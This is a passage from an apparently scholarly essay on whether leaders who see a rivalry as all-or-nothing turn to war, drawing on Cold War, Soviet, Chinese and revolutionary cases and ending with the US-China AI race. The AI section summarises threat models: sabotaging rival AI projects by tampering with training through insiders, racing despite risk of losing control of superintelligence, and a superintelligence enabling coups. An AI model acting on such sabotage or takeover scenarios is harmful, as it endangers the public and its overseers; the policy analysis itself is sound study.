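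William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed the debate from declassified papers, give a large role to Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department. In 1964 he argued that the Chinese would be cautious with a small arsenal, which would mainly help deter attacks on China itself. He also argued that a strike might miss facilities American intelligence had not found, would probably delay the programme by only a few years, and would make the United States look like the aggressor. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's chief advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador was not interested. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

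The main change between 1963 and 1964 was in how officials judged the stakes. Robert Johnson persuaded them that they could live with a Chinese bomb, so they no longer thought a strike was worth even limited downsides. We can't tell from this case what a president who thought a Chinese bomb intolerable would have done, because Kennedy was assassinated before he had to decide. But an alarming belief about a rival can fade when somebody has time to examine it and is assigned to do so, as nobody was in Tokyo in 1941.

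### Gorbachev and a loss that became total

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more than any of these leaders feared losing. In December 1988 he announced a cut of half a million troops. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and in 1990 he accepted a united Germany inside NATO. The Soviet Union still had over 30,000 nuclear warheads when it ceased to exist at the end of 1991.

Those warheads help explain his calm, since nobody was likely to invade a country that had them. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline left him little choice but to retreat. Other scholars put more weight on his ideas, because a different leader could have held on to Eastern Europe by force for years, at great cost. Gorbachev had stopped believing in a struggle to the death between social systems, and he hoped that reform and cooperation would make the Soviet Union stronger.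 His case is therefore evidence against the idea that a huge loss inevitably makes leaders fight, but it offers little evidence about leaders who believe the loss will be total.

The loss also came in stages. Each concession was bearable by itself, much as in Fearon's result about small concessions preventing war, and Gorbachev had little power left by the time the state's survival was in question. His restraint had limits even before then. In January 1991, Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius while trying to stop Lithuania from leaving the union, although he denied ordering it.

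Some of Gorbachev's colleagues did think everything was at stake. On 18 August 1991, a group including his vice president, his defence minister and the head of the KGB had him detained at his holiday house in Crimea, and the next morning they declared a state of emergency. They told the public that the homeland was in mortal danger, banned most newspapers and suspended political parties, but they did not attack another country. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because protesters stayed in the streets and special forces officers refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

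### Which restraints would survive an easy victory

Several restraints usually worked together in these cases, so the table gives only the clearest example of each.

| Restraint | Clearest example | If victory looked cheap and certain |
|---|---|---|
| Poor odds | American war plans, 1945–49 | Disappears |
| Fear of ruin | Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1962 | Disappears |
| Belief that time was on one's side | Eisenhower's policy from October 1953 | Survives only if waiting is almost sure to succeed |
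| Moral refusal | Truman's rejection of preventive war | Can survive |
| Institutions | The removal of General Anderson | Can survive if the leader obeys them |

A leader who expects to win easily is, by definition, not restrained by poor odds or fear of ruin. Those two restraints did the most to hold leaders back in the American cases, so decades of nuclear peace offer only limited reassurance about such a leader.

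The third restraint becomes much weaker. In the earlier model of odds and ruin, suppose an attack is certain to succeed, carries no risk of ruin and loses the leader only 5. If the stakes are 100, he still prefers to wait if he thinks his chance of winning without fighting is above 95 percent. If the stakes are 500, that chance has to be above 99 percent. Eisenhower was fairly confident of winning a long rivalry, but hardly that confident.

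If victory required few deaths, the moral objection to killing millions of civilians would lose some of its force, and so would Eisenhower's question about what to do with a devastated continent. The objection to attacking a country that has not attacked would remain. It is the only restraint in the table that does not depend on circumstances the leader could hope to change. Ridgway and Robert Kennedy both held it, but neither made the final decision, and no president in these cases had to rely on it alone.

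General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force from 1948 to 1957, came closest to believing that victory was certain and would involve few losses. He said long afterwards that at one time in the 1950s the United States could have beaten Russia while losing little more than it normally lost in flying accidents. He left out what Soviet troops might have done to Western Europe, and the decision was not his. Truman had insisted that only the president could decide to use the bomb, and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington in December 1950 to make sure that this would not change. This arrangement restrained generals who wanted a war that the president did not want, but it would not have restrained a president who wanted one, because the same generals would have been ready to carry out his order.

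## Whether the framing causes the motive or excuses it

Leaders who choose aggression often say that everything is at stake, and there are several possible explanations. The belief may have given them a new reason to attack. They may have already wanted conquest and found the claim a respectable way to argue for it. A rival's growing strength may have led them both to talk this way and to fight, without the talk affecting the decision to fight. Or a crisis may have brought to power people who had thought this way for years.

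| What happened | Timing | Private records | If the threat recedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief produced the motive | Alarm comes before any plan for conquest | Leaders are as alarmed in private as in public, and discuss conquest as a way out | They lose interest in conquest |
| The motive produced the talk | Plans come before the alarm | Leaders discuss what they will gain and how to win support | They find another reason |
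| A real threat produced both | Alarm and plans both follow a visible change in the rival's strength | Opponents of war also describe the danger as grave | Both fade |
| The crisis selected the leader | Policy changes when the leader does | His old letters and speeches contain the same ideas | He carries on until somebody replaces him |

The effect of a real threat is hard to separate from the effect of believing that everything is at stake, because a threat can influence leaders only through what they believe about it. The question is whether seeing the danger as total has any effect beyond that of seeing it as serious. Suppose two ministers read the same intelligence reports. One concludes that the rival will take a border province, and the other that it will permanently end the nation's independence. If both vote for war, and would have done so on any reading that made the danger serious,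 the second minister's belief that everything was at stake did not affect the vote.

History seldom shows what leaders do when a threat recedes, because the war usually comes first. The American "missile gap" is a partial exception. In his 1960 campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to estimate that it had no more than 25 launchers. Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reportedly explained that this was the smallest number Congress would accept. The episode concerns weapons rather than conquest, but if a policy continues after the danger used to justify it has receded, there must have been other reasons for it.

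### Selling the threat

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder (not the Snyder who criticised Mearsheimer) gives a detailed account of how that support forms. He asks why industrial great powers kept expanding after expansion had begun to make them poorer and less safe. His answer starts with the groups that gain from expansion, such as colonial traders, arms manufacturers, admirals and generals. Each gains a lot from its own project, while the losses are spread among so many taxpayers that each hardly notices them. These groups also know the most about the places and weapons involved, so outsiders find it hard to contradict them.

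Usually no single group is strong enough to get its way, so groups trade support. Suppose three groups each have a project that gives its backers 10 and takes 15 from everyone else. Each of the other two groups loses 2, and the general public loses the remaining 11. If all three projects go ahead, each group comes out 6 ahead, while the public loses 33. A ruler who cared about the whole country would have rejected all three.

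Germany before 1914 is one of Snyder's main examples. Landowners got tariffs on grain, which hurt Russian farmers. The navy and heavy industry got a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and the army got its plan for attacking France. Together these policies made Germany more enemies than any of these groups would have chosen. The government could then point to a ring of hostile powers as proof that Germany had to break out, although its own policies had done much to create the ring.

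The coalition has to win public support for this, and Snyder describes the arguments such coalitions repeatedly use. They claim that the country can be safe only if it expands, that one small loss will bring down the rest like dominoes, and that whoever attacks first has the advantage. They also tend to describe the enemy as relentlessly hostile but likely to back down when confronted. An all-or-nothing framing fits easily among these claims. It helps the coalition because people are less likely to question whether a tariff or a battleship is worthwhile when the nation's survival seems to depend on it.

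Snyder expects the worst excesses where a few concentrated interests share power, as in imperial Germany and in Japan before the Second World War. Democracies do better because the people who bear the burden of expansion can vote, and open debate exposes weak arguments. A strong central leadership, such as the Soviet Politburo after Stalin, also has some reason to consider the interests of the whole state. If he is right, the amount of all-or-nothing talk should depend more on who shares power at home than on how strong the rival is.

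A leader may also inflate a threat for his own benefit. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) presents a model in which democratic leaders generally avoid disputes with other states, but risk them in the hope of staying in power when they are in unusual danger of losing office. Historians checking when the alarm began should therefore look at elections and scandals as well as events abroad.

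Snyder's account has weaknesses. Fareed Zakaria objected in a 1992 review that Snyder assumes international politics rewards restraint, and so attributes any large expansion to a fault in domestic politics. Hindsight also makes it easier to call a fear a myth. And gaining from a belief does not show that someone is lying about it. An admiral who says that the country will perish without more ships may have joined the navy because he believed it.

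A threat that leaders promote only to win support can still end up causing a war. Snyder calls this "blowback". The people who spread a myth may come to believe it, or may find that they cannot back down from it in public. Children who learn it at school may later govern by it. The people promoting the threat and the people they persuade can also have different motives from the start. If a minister who wants colonies persuades a frightened parliament to vote for war, the framing is his excuse, but it also causes the parliament to vote as it does. So historians who show that some of the talk was cynical still have to ask whether the war could have happened without the people who took it seriously.

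### Why famous wars mislead

Most of what people know about leaders who thought everything was at stake comes from wars. That is a bad sample even if the historians get every case right. Imagine 100 leaders, each facing a rival:

| | Attack | Hold back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe everything is at stake | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Do not believe it | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Twenty percent of the believers attack, compared with 10 percent of the others, so in this group the belief goes with twice the risk of war. Someone who studied only the 12 attackers might conclude that the belief hardly matters, because eight of them lacked it, while someone who knew only about the four believers who attacked might conclude that it always leads to war. The 16 believers who held back are the hardest to notice, because few people write about wars that did not happen.

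Public speeches also make the belief look more common among attackers than it is. If half of the eight attackers who lacked the belief claimed to hold it to rally the public, eight of the 12 wars would come with all-or-nothing speeches, though only four attackers held the belief.

The difference between 20 and 10 percent could also be due to chance. If the belief had no effect and the 12 attackers were distributed at random among the 100 leaders, at least four of them would be among the 20 believers about one time in five.

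Even a real difference would not show that the belief caused the attacks. Suppose that 48 of the 100 leaders face a rival that is growing quickly, and that all 12 attackers are among them. Suppose also that 16 of the 48 are believers, and that four of these believers and eight of the other 32 leaders attack. A quarter of each group attacks, so the belief makes no difference among leaders in the same danger. Believers attacked more often in the full table only because most of them faced a fast-growing rival.

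### How declining powers behave

Research on declining great powers comes closest to a full count that includes the leaders who held back. In *Graceful Decline*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) compared 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost a place in the ranking by share of economic production and did not regain it for at least five years. According to their summary for the Belfer Center, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the declining state retrenched, or reduced its commitments to match its means, in 11 to 15 of the cases, depending on how strictly one counts. War broke out near the change of rank in one to four cases.

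Declining powers were 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state, and markedly less likely to escalate one. Their military spending rose 2.2 percent over five years, compared with 8.4 percent for other great powers. States in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in that time, about twice as many as usual. Democracies and dictatorships retrenched about equally often.

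MacDonald and Parent found that the states declining fastest retrenched the most and were the most likely to avoid disputes. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the motive claim, because if a shortage of time pushes leaders to gamble, those states should have been the most aggressive.

The two authors later reworked the argument in a book. According to Defense One's review (2018), they examined 16 cases of decline and found that most states responded cautiously, cutting back promptly and in proportion, because they feared that overspending would bankrupt them and end their independence.

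The losses in these cases were seldom total, however. A country that slips from second to third in economic output still has its army, its borders and a chance to recover. Six of the 15 retrenching states regained their former rank. None of the other three did, but with the same 40 percent chance of recovery, all three would still fail about one time in five. The motive claim is about leaders who find decline unbearable, and leaders who can bear it should behave as MacDonald and Parent describe. They also measure changes of rank that actually took place, whereas Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg feared a weakness still some years away.

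### Expected decline and preventive war

Most data sets record how strong states were in the past, but a leader considering preventive war cares how strong a rival will become. Bell and Johnson, in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), built a statistical model to predict each state's future power and used the predictions as a proxy for leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's predicted chance of winning a future war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it now, which supports the logic of the commitment problem. But war between any two countries is so rare that even a large proportional increase in its probability would leave peace by far the most likely outcome in a given year.

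This finding and MacDonald and Parent's can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose a great power has ten rivals and normally has a 2 percent chance each year of starting a dispute with each of them. As it declines, that chance falls to 1 percent for nine of them but rises to 5 percent for the one that is overtaking it. The great power would then start 30 percent fewer disputes on average, but would be two and a half times as likely to start one with the rival it fears.

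Bell and Johnson's measure is still a forecast made by researchers, so it gives the same number for a leader who is terrified of a rival's growth as for one who has not noticed it. The online course chapter *Commitment Problems* teaches a simpler method, which uses the changes in the balance of power that later took place. This method is even further from measuring what leaders believed, because they did not know what would happen. It can also confuse cause and effect, because a war can itself change the balance of power.

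The study behind *Replication Data for: Unfair fights* finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts out far stronger than the rising one, and not especially likely as the two approach equality. A country that is much stronger than its rival can attack at little risk to itself, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. This suggests that decisions to attack depend heavily on the chances of winning and the expected losses, whatever leaders say about the stakes.

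### Leaders who were already gamblers

The strongest support for the idea that crises select a certain kind of leader comes from research on revolutions. In *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict* (2013), Jeff Colgan used his own data set of revolutionary leaders since 1945, roughly defined as those who took power by force or mass uprising and then tried to transform their country's institutions. He found that they were more likely than other leaders to get into international conflicts. Cautious people seldom try to overthrow a government, and Colgan argued that revolutions select leaders who are ambitious and willing to take risks.

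This selection may also make them overconfident. If 100 rebels each have a 10 percent chance of success, about ten will take power. Each of the ten has staked everything once and won, and may credit their own judgement rather than luck.

*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, suggests something similar from a broader data set of more than 2,400 leaders who held power between 1875 and 2004. According to a review in War on the Rocks, the book links starting wars to several experiences, including coming to power in a coup, having fought in a rebellion, and having served in the military without seeing combat. Age also matters. The reviewer compares the book's predictions to weather forecasts because they are quite uncertain.

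A leader's character is only part of the explanation. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, show that revolutions often end in the rule of one man whom no strong institution can restrain or punish. These revolutions are significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that produce other forms of government. Many revolutionaries in those other governments may be just as bold, but they have colleagues who can stop them.

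The upheaval of a revolution can also cause conflict. Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, argue that a revolution affects other countries both by disrupting established relationships and through what the new leader does in office. If disruption is the main cause, the danger should fade as governments get used to the new regime, but if the leader is the main cause, it should last until he leaves office. Revolutionaries may also have good reason to feel threatened. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, the year after the Iranian revolution, so an Iranian leader who said afterwards that the revolution's survival was at stake was describing a real threat.

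There is also some evidence about control at home. *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, which uses data from 1955 to 2004, finds that revolutionary leaders are more likely than other leaders to begin a genocide or politicide (the mass killing of political opponents). The study points to their commitment to transforming society, their belief that violence works, and the disciplined organisations they built while fighting for power. A disciplined organisation gives a leader the opportunity to kill, so the part of the result it explains is not evidence about his motive.

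Rotzer and Uzonyi's work on military conscription bears more directly on the totalitarian motive. Many leaders have introduced conscription in peacetime, although governments usually describe it as a response to foreign danger. In *Revolutionary Leaders and the Onset of Conscription*, Rotzer and Uzonyi show statistically that revolutionary leaders are more likely to introduce it, and argue that these leaders use the army partly to teach large numbers of people their vision for the new state. If so, a policy that looks like preparation for a national emergency may be intended more to remake society.

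These studies measured changes in economic rank, predicted military strength and how leaders came to power, but not whether leaders believed that everything was at stake. Revolutionaries may hold that belief more often than career politicians, but the data can't separate its effect from that of their ambition, taste for risk or loyal armies.

### Measuring the belief itself

A study of the belief would have to begin with a list of dangerous situations chosen without regard to how they ended. One possible starting point is the International Crisis Behavior project, a long-running academic data set that covers roughly 500 international crises since 1918, including many that ended without a war. It records the gravest threat each government's leaders perceived, with a threat to the state's existence as the highest level. That level is closer to an all-or-nothing belief than anything in the statistics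 above, but the data set does not record whether leaders thought the result would be permanent or whether they thought they could share the prize. A list of crises also omits leaders who were calm enough to avoid one, so the study would need to include quieter periods in which a rival was growing fast.

Researchers would then read cabinet minutes, diaries and intelligence reports from before each decision, and ignore memoirs. They would record whether each leader accepted each of the five claims in an all-or-nothing framing, from the size of the prize to the shortage of time. They would also record what he thought his chances were and what he had wanted before the danger appeared. Ideally the researchers would not know how the crisis ended. That is impossible with a famous war, but an assistant could give them individual documents with the names and dates removed.

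Comparing ministers who attended the same meetings would be especially useful, because they faced the same rival and mostly read the same reports. Researchers could see whether the ministers who thought everything was at stake were the ones who argued for war. A minister who already wants war has reason to exaggerate the stakes in a meeting, so researchers should judge his beliefs from letters or papers he wrote before anyone proposed an attack.

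Sudden news would help show whether leaders' alarm came before their ambitions. The Soviet bomb test of August 1949 came earlier than most American officials had expected, and their ambitions had nothing to do with its timing. Researchers could compare what the same people wrote that spring and that autumn to see who became more alarmed, and whether any of them went from opposing a preventive war to supporting one.

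The study would need to measure conquest separately from control at home, such as arrests of opponents and closures of newspapers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between attack rates of 20 and 10 percent, at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 200 leaders who held the belief and 200 who did not. There may not be 200 believers with good enough historical records, so a realistic study could detect only a larger difference.

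Good records are also easier to get for some leaders than for others. Democracies eventually open many of their archives, but most dictatorships do so only if they fall. Allied armies captured the German government's files in 1945, and American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings in 2003. A dictator who thought everything was at stake, stayed at peace and died in office may have left nothing that outsiders can read. Suppose researchers could read the papers of all 12 attackers among the 100 imaginary leaders, but the papers of only half the leaders who held back. The believers would seem to attack 33 percent of the time instead of 20, and the others 18 percent instead of 10. The belief would still appear to nearly double the risk, but war would look much more common than it was. If the papers of believers who held back were especially hard to get, the comparison between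 the two groups would be wrong too.

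## Advanced AI as the present test of the claim

Historians can read much of what German and Japanese leaders told one another before they chose war, but nobody outside government can yet do that for the leaders deciding about AI. The evidence comes from their speeches and policies, strategists' arguments, and games in which other people play the leaders. One advantage over the historical cases is that hindsight can't distort this evidence, because nobody knows how the contest will end.

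### What American leaders seem to believe

In September 2026 Trump said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead. This is only part of an all-or-nothing framing, because he described a great prize with a single winner but did not say that the result would be permanent. Since he was sure the United States would stay ahead, he also had no reason to think that time was running out.

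His government's conduct doesn't suggest that he expects a final contest either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A leader who thought that a Chinese superintelligence would end American independence would be very unlikely to let China buy chips that could help build one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress did recommend a crash programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. But Katzke and Futerman observed that December that most American policymakers still wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

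Trump's vocabulary is weak evidence of his beliefs about AI. He now calls all AI "super intelligence" because he considers the usual name inaccurate, so an American official who uses the phrase may mean an ordinary chatbot.

Other leaders have used similar slogans without acting on them. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly on it and that Russia would share what it learned. Russia then spent far less on AI than the United States or China, which suggests that Putin did not believe his claim about AI and world rule.

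### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

For years, Chinese leaders have called AI important without describing it as a final contest. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, and called for self-reliance in chips and software. That August the government published a plan to spread AI through industry, public services and administration. If Chinese leaders expected a single breakthrough to decide everything, they would probably focus more on reaching it first and less on getting factories to use existing AI.

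Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge AI risk researcher, who concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think that some of these actors believe what they say, while others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and stand to gain from policies meant to beat China. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies with the interest groups in Jack Snyder's account of how empires talk themselves into expansion.

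Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion holds most strongly for public statements. If Chinese leaders privately expected superintelligence to determine who rules, they would have reason to keep quiet about it. But a large project would be hard to hide, because foreign intelligence agencies could watch for its electricity use, chip purchases and researchers' movements. Rendall and his co-authors also see much less secrecy around AI than in the nuclear arms race.

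Chinese views may be changing. In September 2025 the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba said that it was working towards superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military analysts saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power, even though a private company had built it. If they see other companies the same way, they may take an American executive's promise of military superiority over China as a statement from the government. Katzke and Futerman give an example from 2024, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a coalition of democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

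### China's wars

China's record of war is evidence of how its leaders respond to fear. The People's Republic took control of Tibet in 1950–51 and fought the United States in Korea from 1950 to 1953, India in 1962, the Soviet Union along their border in 1969, and Vietnam in 1979. It has fought no war since, though its navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988 and its soldiers killed 20 Indians in a border brawl in 2020.

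The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel studied all 23 of China's territorial disputes since 1949 in *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008). China offered compromises in 17 of them, often giving up much of the land it had claimed, and used force in six. Fravel found that it tended to use force when its bargaining position in a dispute was getting worse, as when India sent troops into contested areas before the war of 1962. This fits the claim that leaders become more aggressive when they think their chance to act is disappearing. However, unrest at home made the Chinese government more willing to compromise with its neighbours, because it wanted their help or at least quiet borders.

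Some people think that China has been restrained since 1979 because it was weak, and that a stronger China will behave differently. They may well be right about Taiwan, but weakness does not convincingly explain all of China's restraint. China fought most often when it was poorest, and it attacked American troops in Korea when it had no atomic bomb and the United States had hundreds. Its economy has grown roughly fortyfold since its last war. However, its earlier enemies were mostly within marching distance, whereas it could not have invaded Taiwan without a navy that it has only recently built. Its nuclear arsenal has also grown quickly, and Katzke and Futerman note that this has cast some doubt on its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

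Taiwan is also where a belief in decisive AI would matter soonest, because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. An invasion would probably wreck those factories and hurt everyone, but a government that thought it was losing the AI race might welcome anything that slowed the country ahead. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. China is in a much better position than Japan was under the oil embargo of 1941, because it makes its own chips and can legally buy some American ones. Its leaders face nothing like Suzuki's count of the months until Japan's fuel ran out.

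### Whether a frightened state would attack

Strategists disagree about what leaders would do if they came to believe that the first superintelligence would settle everything, partly because the strategists start from different assumptions. James Fearon sets out his doubts in a chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

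| Work | Would the first owner gain a decisive advantage? | Would a rival attack to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Assumed for the sake of argument | A serious danger under that assumption |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Possible | Yes, beginning with sabotage |
| Burdette and Demelash | Depends on how fast AI advances and whether the lead lasts | Unlikely in absolute terms |
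| Fearon | Unlikely against a nuclear-armed state | Not justified, though panic is possible |
| Rendall and colleagues | Uncertain | Hard to imagine now, but likelier if an intelligence explosion is visible |

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing to build superintelligence are also reasons against it. Americans who want to race assume that superintelligence would overwhelm every other military and that governments understand this. But if Chinese leaders understand it, they must see an American project as a threat to their country's survival and have reason to attack it before it is finished. They might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles. The United States could avoid this danger only if China had not grasped what superintelligence meant, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself.

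If China doesn't understand what is at stake, the main reason for racing disappears, but secrecy on that scale is unlikely. China may instead think it can win. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That belief should make an attack less likely for now, but a close race leaves neither side time to make its systems safe. Good security may not help either, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep pace by stealing American research.

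This argument is a persuasive account of why China might want to attack, but it does less to show whether attacking would work. In the earlier model, the frightened leader attacks only if doing so improves his chance of winning. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that cyberattacks would stop a determined programme. Missiles could destroy data centres, but the United States would still have its researchers and could rebuild in safer places. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and better hidden nuclear programme.

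Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more confident about sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes measures that escalate from spying to tampering with a system's training through well-placed or blackmailed insiders, then to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. They argue that data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and that building them underground would take three to five times as long. Because they think a project is so easy to disable, they expect governments to deter one another from seeking a monopoly, much as nuclear powers deter attack. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

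Destroying a rival's data centre is not conquest, and the leader who orders the strike may only want to preserve the existing balance of power. The belief that everything is at stake could therefore make him aggressive without making him expansionist. But if he thinks any future project would threaten his country's survival, one successful strike only delays the threat. He then has to monitor or control what his rival does with its laboratories indefinitely, which is how expansion driven by fear begins.

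### Risking extinction to avoid defeat

Leaders may also respond to the belief without attacking anyone, by building superintelligence faster than they can make it safe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials who think this way could accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of a superintelligence rather than fall behind a rival. If several countries reasoned like this, each would be taking that risk on behalf of humanity.

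The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Manhattan Project, when scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He would accept a risk of three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times his limit.

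Compton thought extinction was far worse than defeat. A greater danger of losing control of AI gives a leader who agrees with him a strong reason to hold back. A leader who thinks defeat would be as bad as extinction, as the American government does in Katzke and Futerman's example, may want to build first even if he expects his own system to be dangerous.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

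Fearon doubts that the loser of an AI race would be at the winner's mercy. He argues that even a superintelligence could not predict which way an army would attack if the general chose his route by tossing a coin and told nobody until he gave the order. He also argues that no one could be confident that it would destroy an enemy's entire nuclear force in one strike, because an enormous number of things would have to go right the first time and no one could rehearse the strike realistically.

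Even if missile defences became perfect, a country could still smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes. Fearon has no answer to a superintelligence that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge of the weapons, although he thinks a world with such a machine would have bigger problems than nuclear strategy.

Fearon uses North Korea to show what a modest deterrent can do. The country has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. If he is right, a Chinese government that came second in AI could keep its country and its regime, so the contest would not be all-or-nothing for China. He thinks AI is more dangerous in the hands of terrorists and propagandists, who could use it to make biological weapons or turn citizens against one another.

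The argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, such as Taiwan. Some of Fearon's countermeasures are also frightening, since a government would hardly feel safe if it suspected that a rival had hidden bombs in its cities. Rendall and his co-authors object that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Fearon's examples are still the best reason to doubt that coming second would mean subjection, because they show how many ways a weaker country could retaliate.

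However, leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller argues in the same RAND collection that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike is not technically feasible. Fearon's reasoning can prevent a war only if leaders accept it before a crisis begins.

### Ruling without other people's help

Every ruler so far has depended on other people to carry out his orders. In December 2024, South Korean troops entered parliament on President Yoon's orders but did little to stop its members from voting, and the Constitutional Court later said that the soldiers' passivity had helped parliament end martial law. During the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, special forces officers refused to storm the parliament building. If machines had done the soldiers' work, both attempts might have succeeded.

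Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share Aschenbrenner's fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, creating what they call an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Autocrats would gain a great deal from this, because they have to fear their own guards and generals as well as the public. But an autocrat who replaced his soldiers with machines would depend on the people who designed and maintained them, and one of those people might have secretly made the machines loyal to someone else.

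Democracies face a similar danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could overwhelm foreign armies, it could also overwhelm the rest of the country that built it. Whichever company, project leader or security agency controlled it could stage a coup much more easily. A superintelligence could in principle refuse unlawful orders, but the public would have to trust whoever decided what it would refuse. A race makes that trust harder because the builders work quickly and in secret. Winning the race might therefore destroy American democracy, which the race was meant to protect.

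Fearon also sees little sense in racing to acquire AI if it could give its owners almost unlimited power, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for citizens to trust even their own leaders with that power.

Most of this explains how a ruler could gain total control, but not why belief in an all-or-nothing contest would make him want it. The belief has more effect on which rules a government agrees to suspend along the way. Someone who thinks a six-month delay could end the country's independence will find it hard to justify public hearings or a long court case.

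In the United States, people have so far used the AI race mainly to argue for freeing companies from regulation. The Trump administration has said that new rules would help competitors, and in September 2026 Trump said that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI. This approach would leave a few companies and one official with most of the decisions about AI, though it falls far short of abolishing independent courts or newspapers. China's case is even less informative, because the Communist Party had banned rival parties and controlled the press for decades before anyone there worried about superintelligence.

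### Games and surveys

The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* is the closest thing to an observation of leaders in an AI race. Teams play governments and AI companies over several turns, choosing what to research, whom to work with and whether to use force. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. According to Katzke and Futerman, governments losing the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Without a treaty that protected their independence, they could see a rival's use of the new technology as a threat to their existence.

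In the games, as in the motive claim, the attackers are countries that are falling behind and fear what the winner will do. But no comparison group played the same game with lower stakes, so the fighting might have come as much from the rules, or from players enjoying a dramatic ending, as from the high stakes. The players risked nothing real, and in Holt and Laury's experiments people were much less cautious with imaginary money than with real money. The organisers could test whether a credible treaty reduces the fighting by giving one to some groups at the start and not to others.

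Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment on how people respond to talk of a race, as part of a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. One group read nothing more. A second group also read a warning that China was on course to win, which compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. A third read that the race could end in a catastrophic war, and a fourth read a message about humanity's common interests. Everyone then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

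The messages did little to change people's opinions. The warning that China might win did not noticeably increase support for military spending. People who read about the danger of war favoured cooperation over military investment, whereas the other groups supported both about equally. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to warn the public. However, one paragraph is a weak treatment, no group was told that defeat would be permanent, and the respondents would not have to make the decision.

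In another experiment, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) asked Americans and Britons whether their country should attack a state that was about to develop nuclear weapons. Support for an attack was more than ten percentage points lower when they described the state as a democracy than when they described it as a non-democracy, even though the weapons were the same. Many people evidently cared about what the state was likely to do with its power, which suggests that reassurance about its intentions could reduce support for an attack.

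### The talks of autumn 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about the dangers of AI. Their negotiators discussed AI during economic consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, after Xi visited Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used Trump's term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

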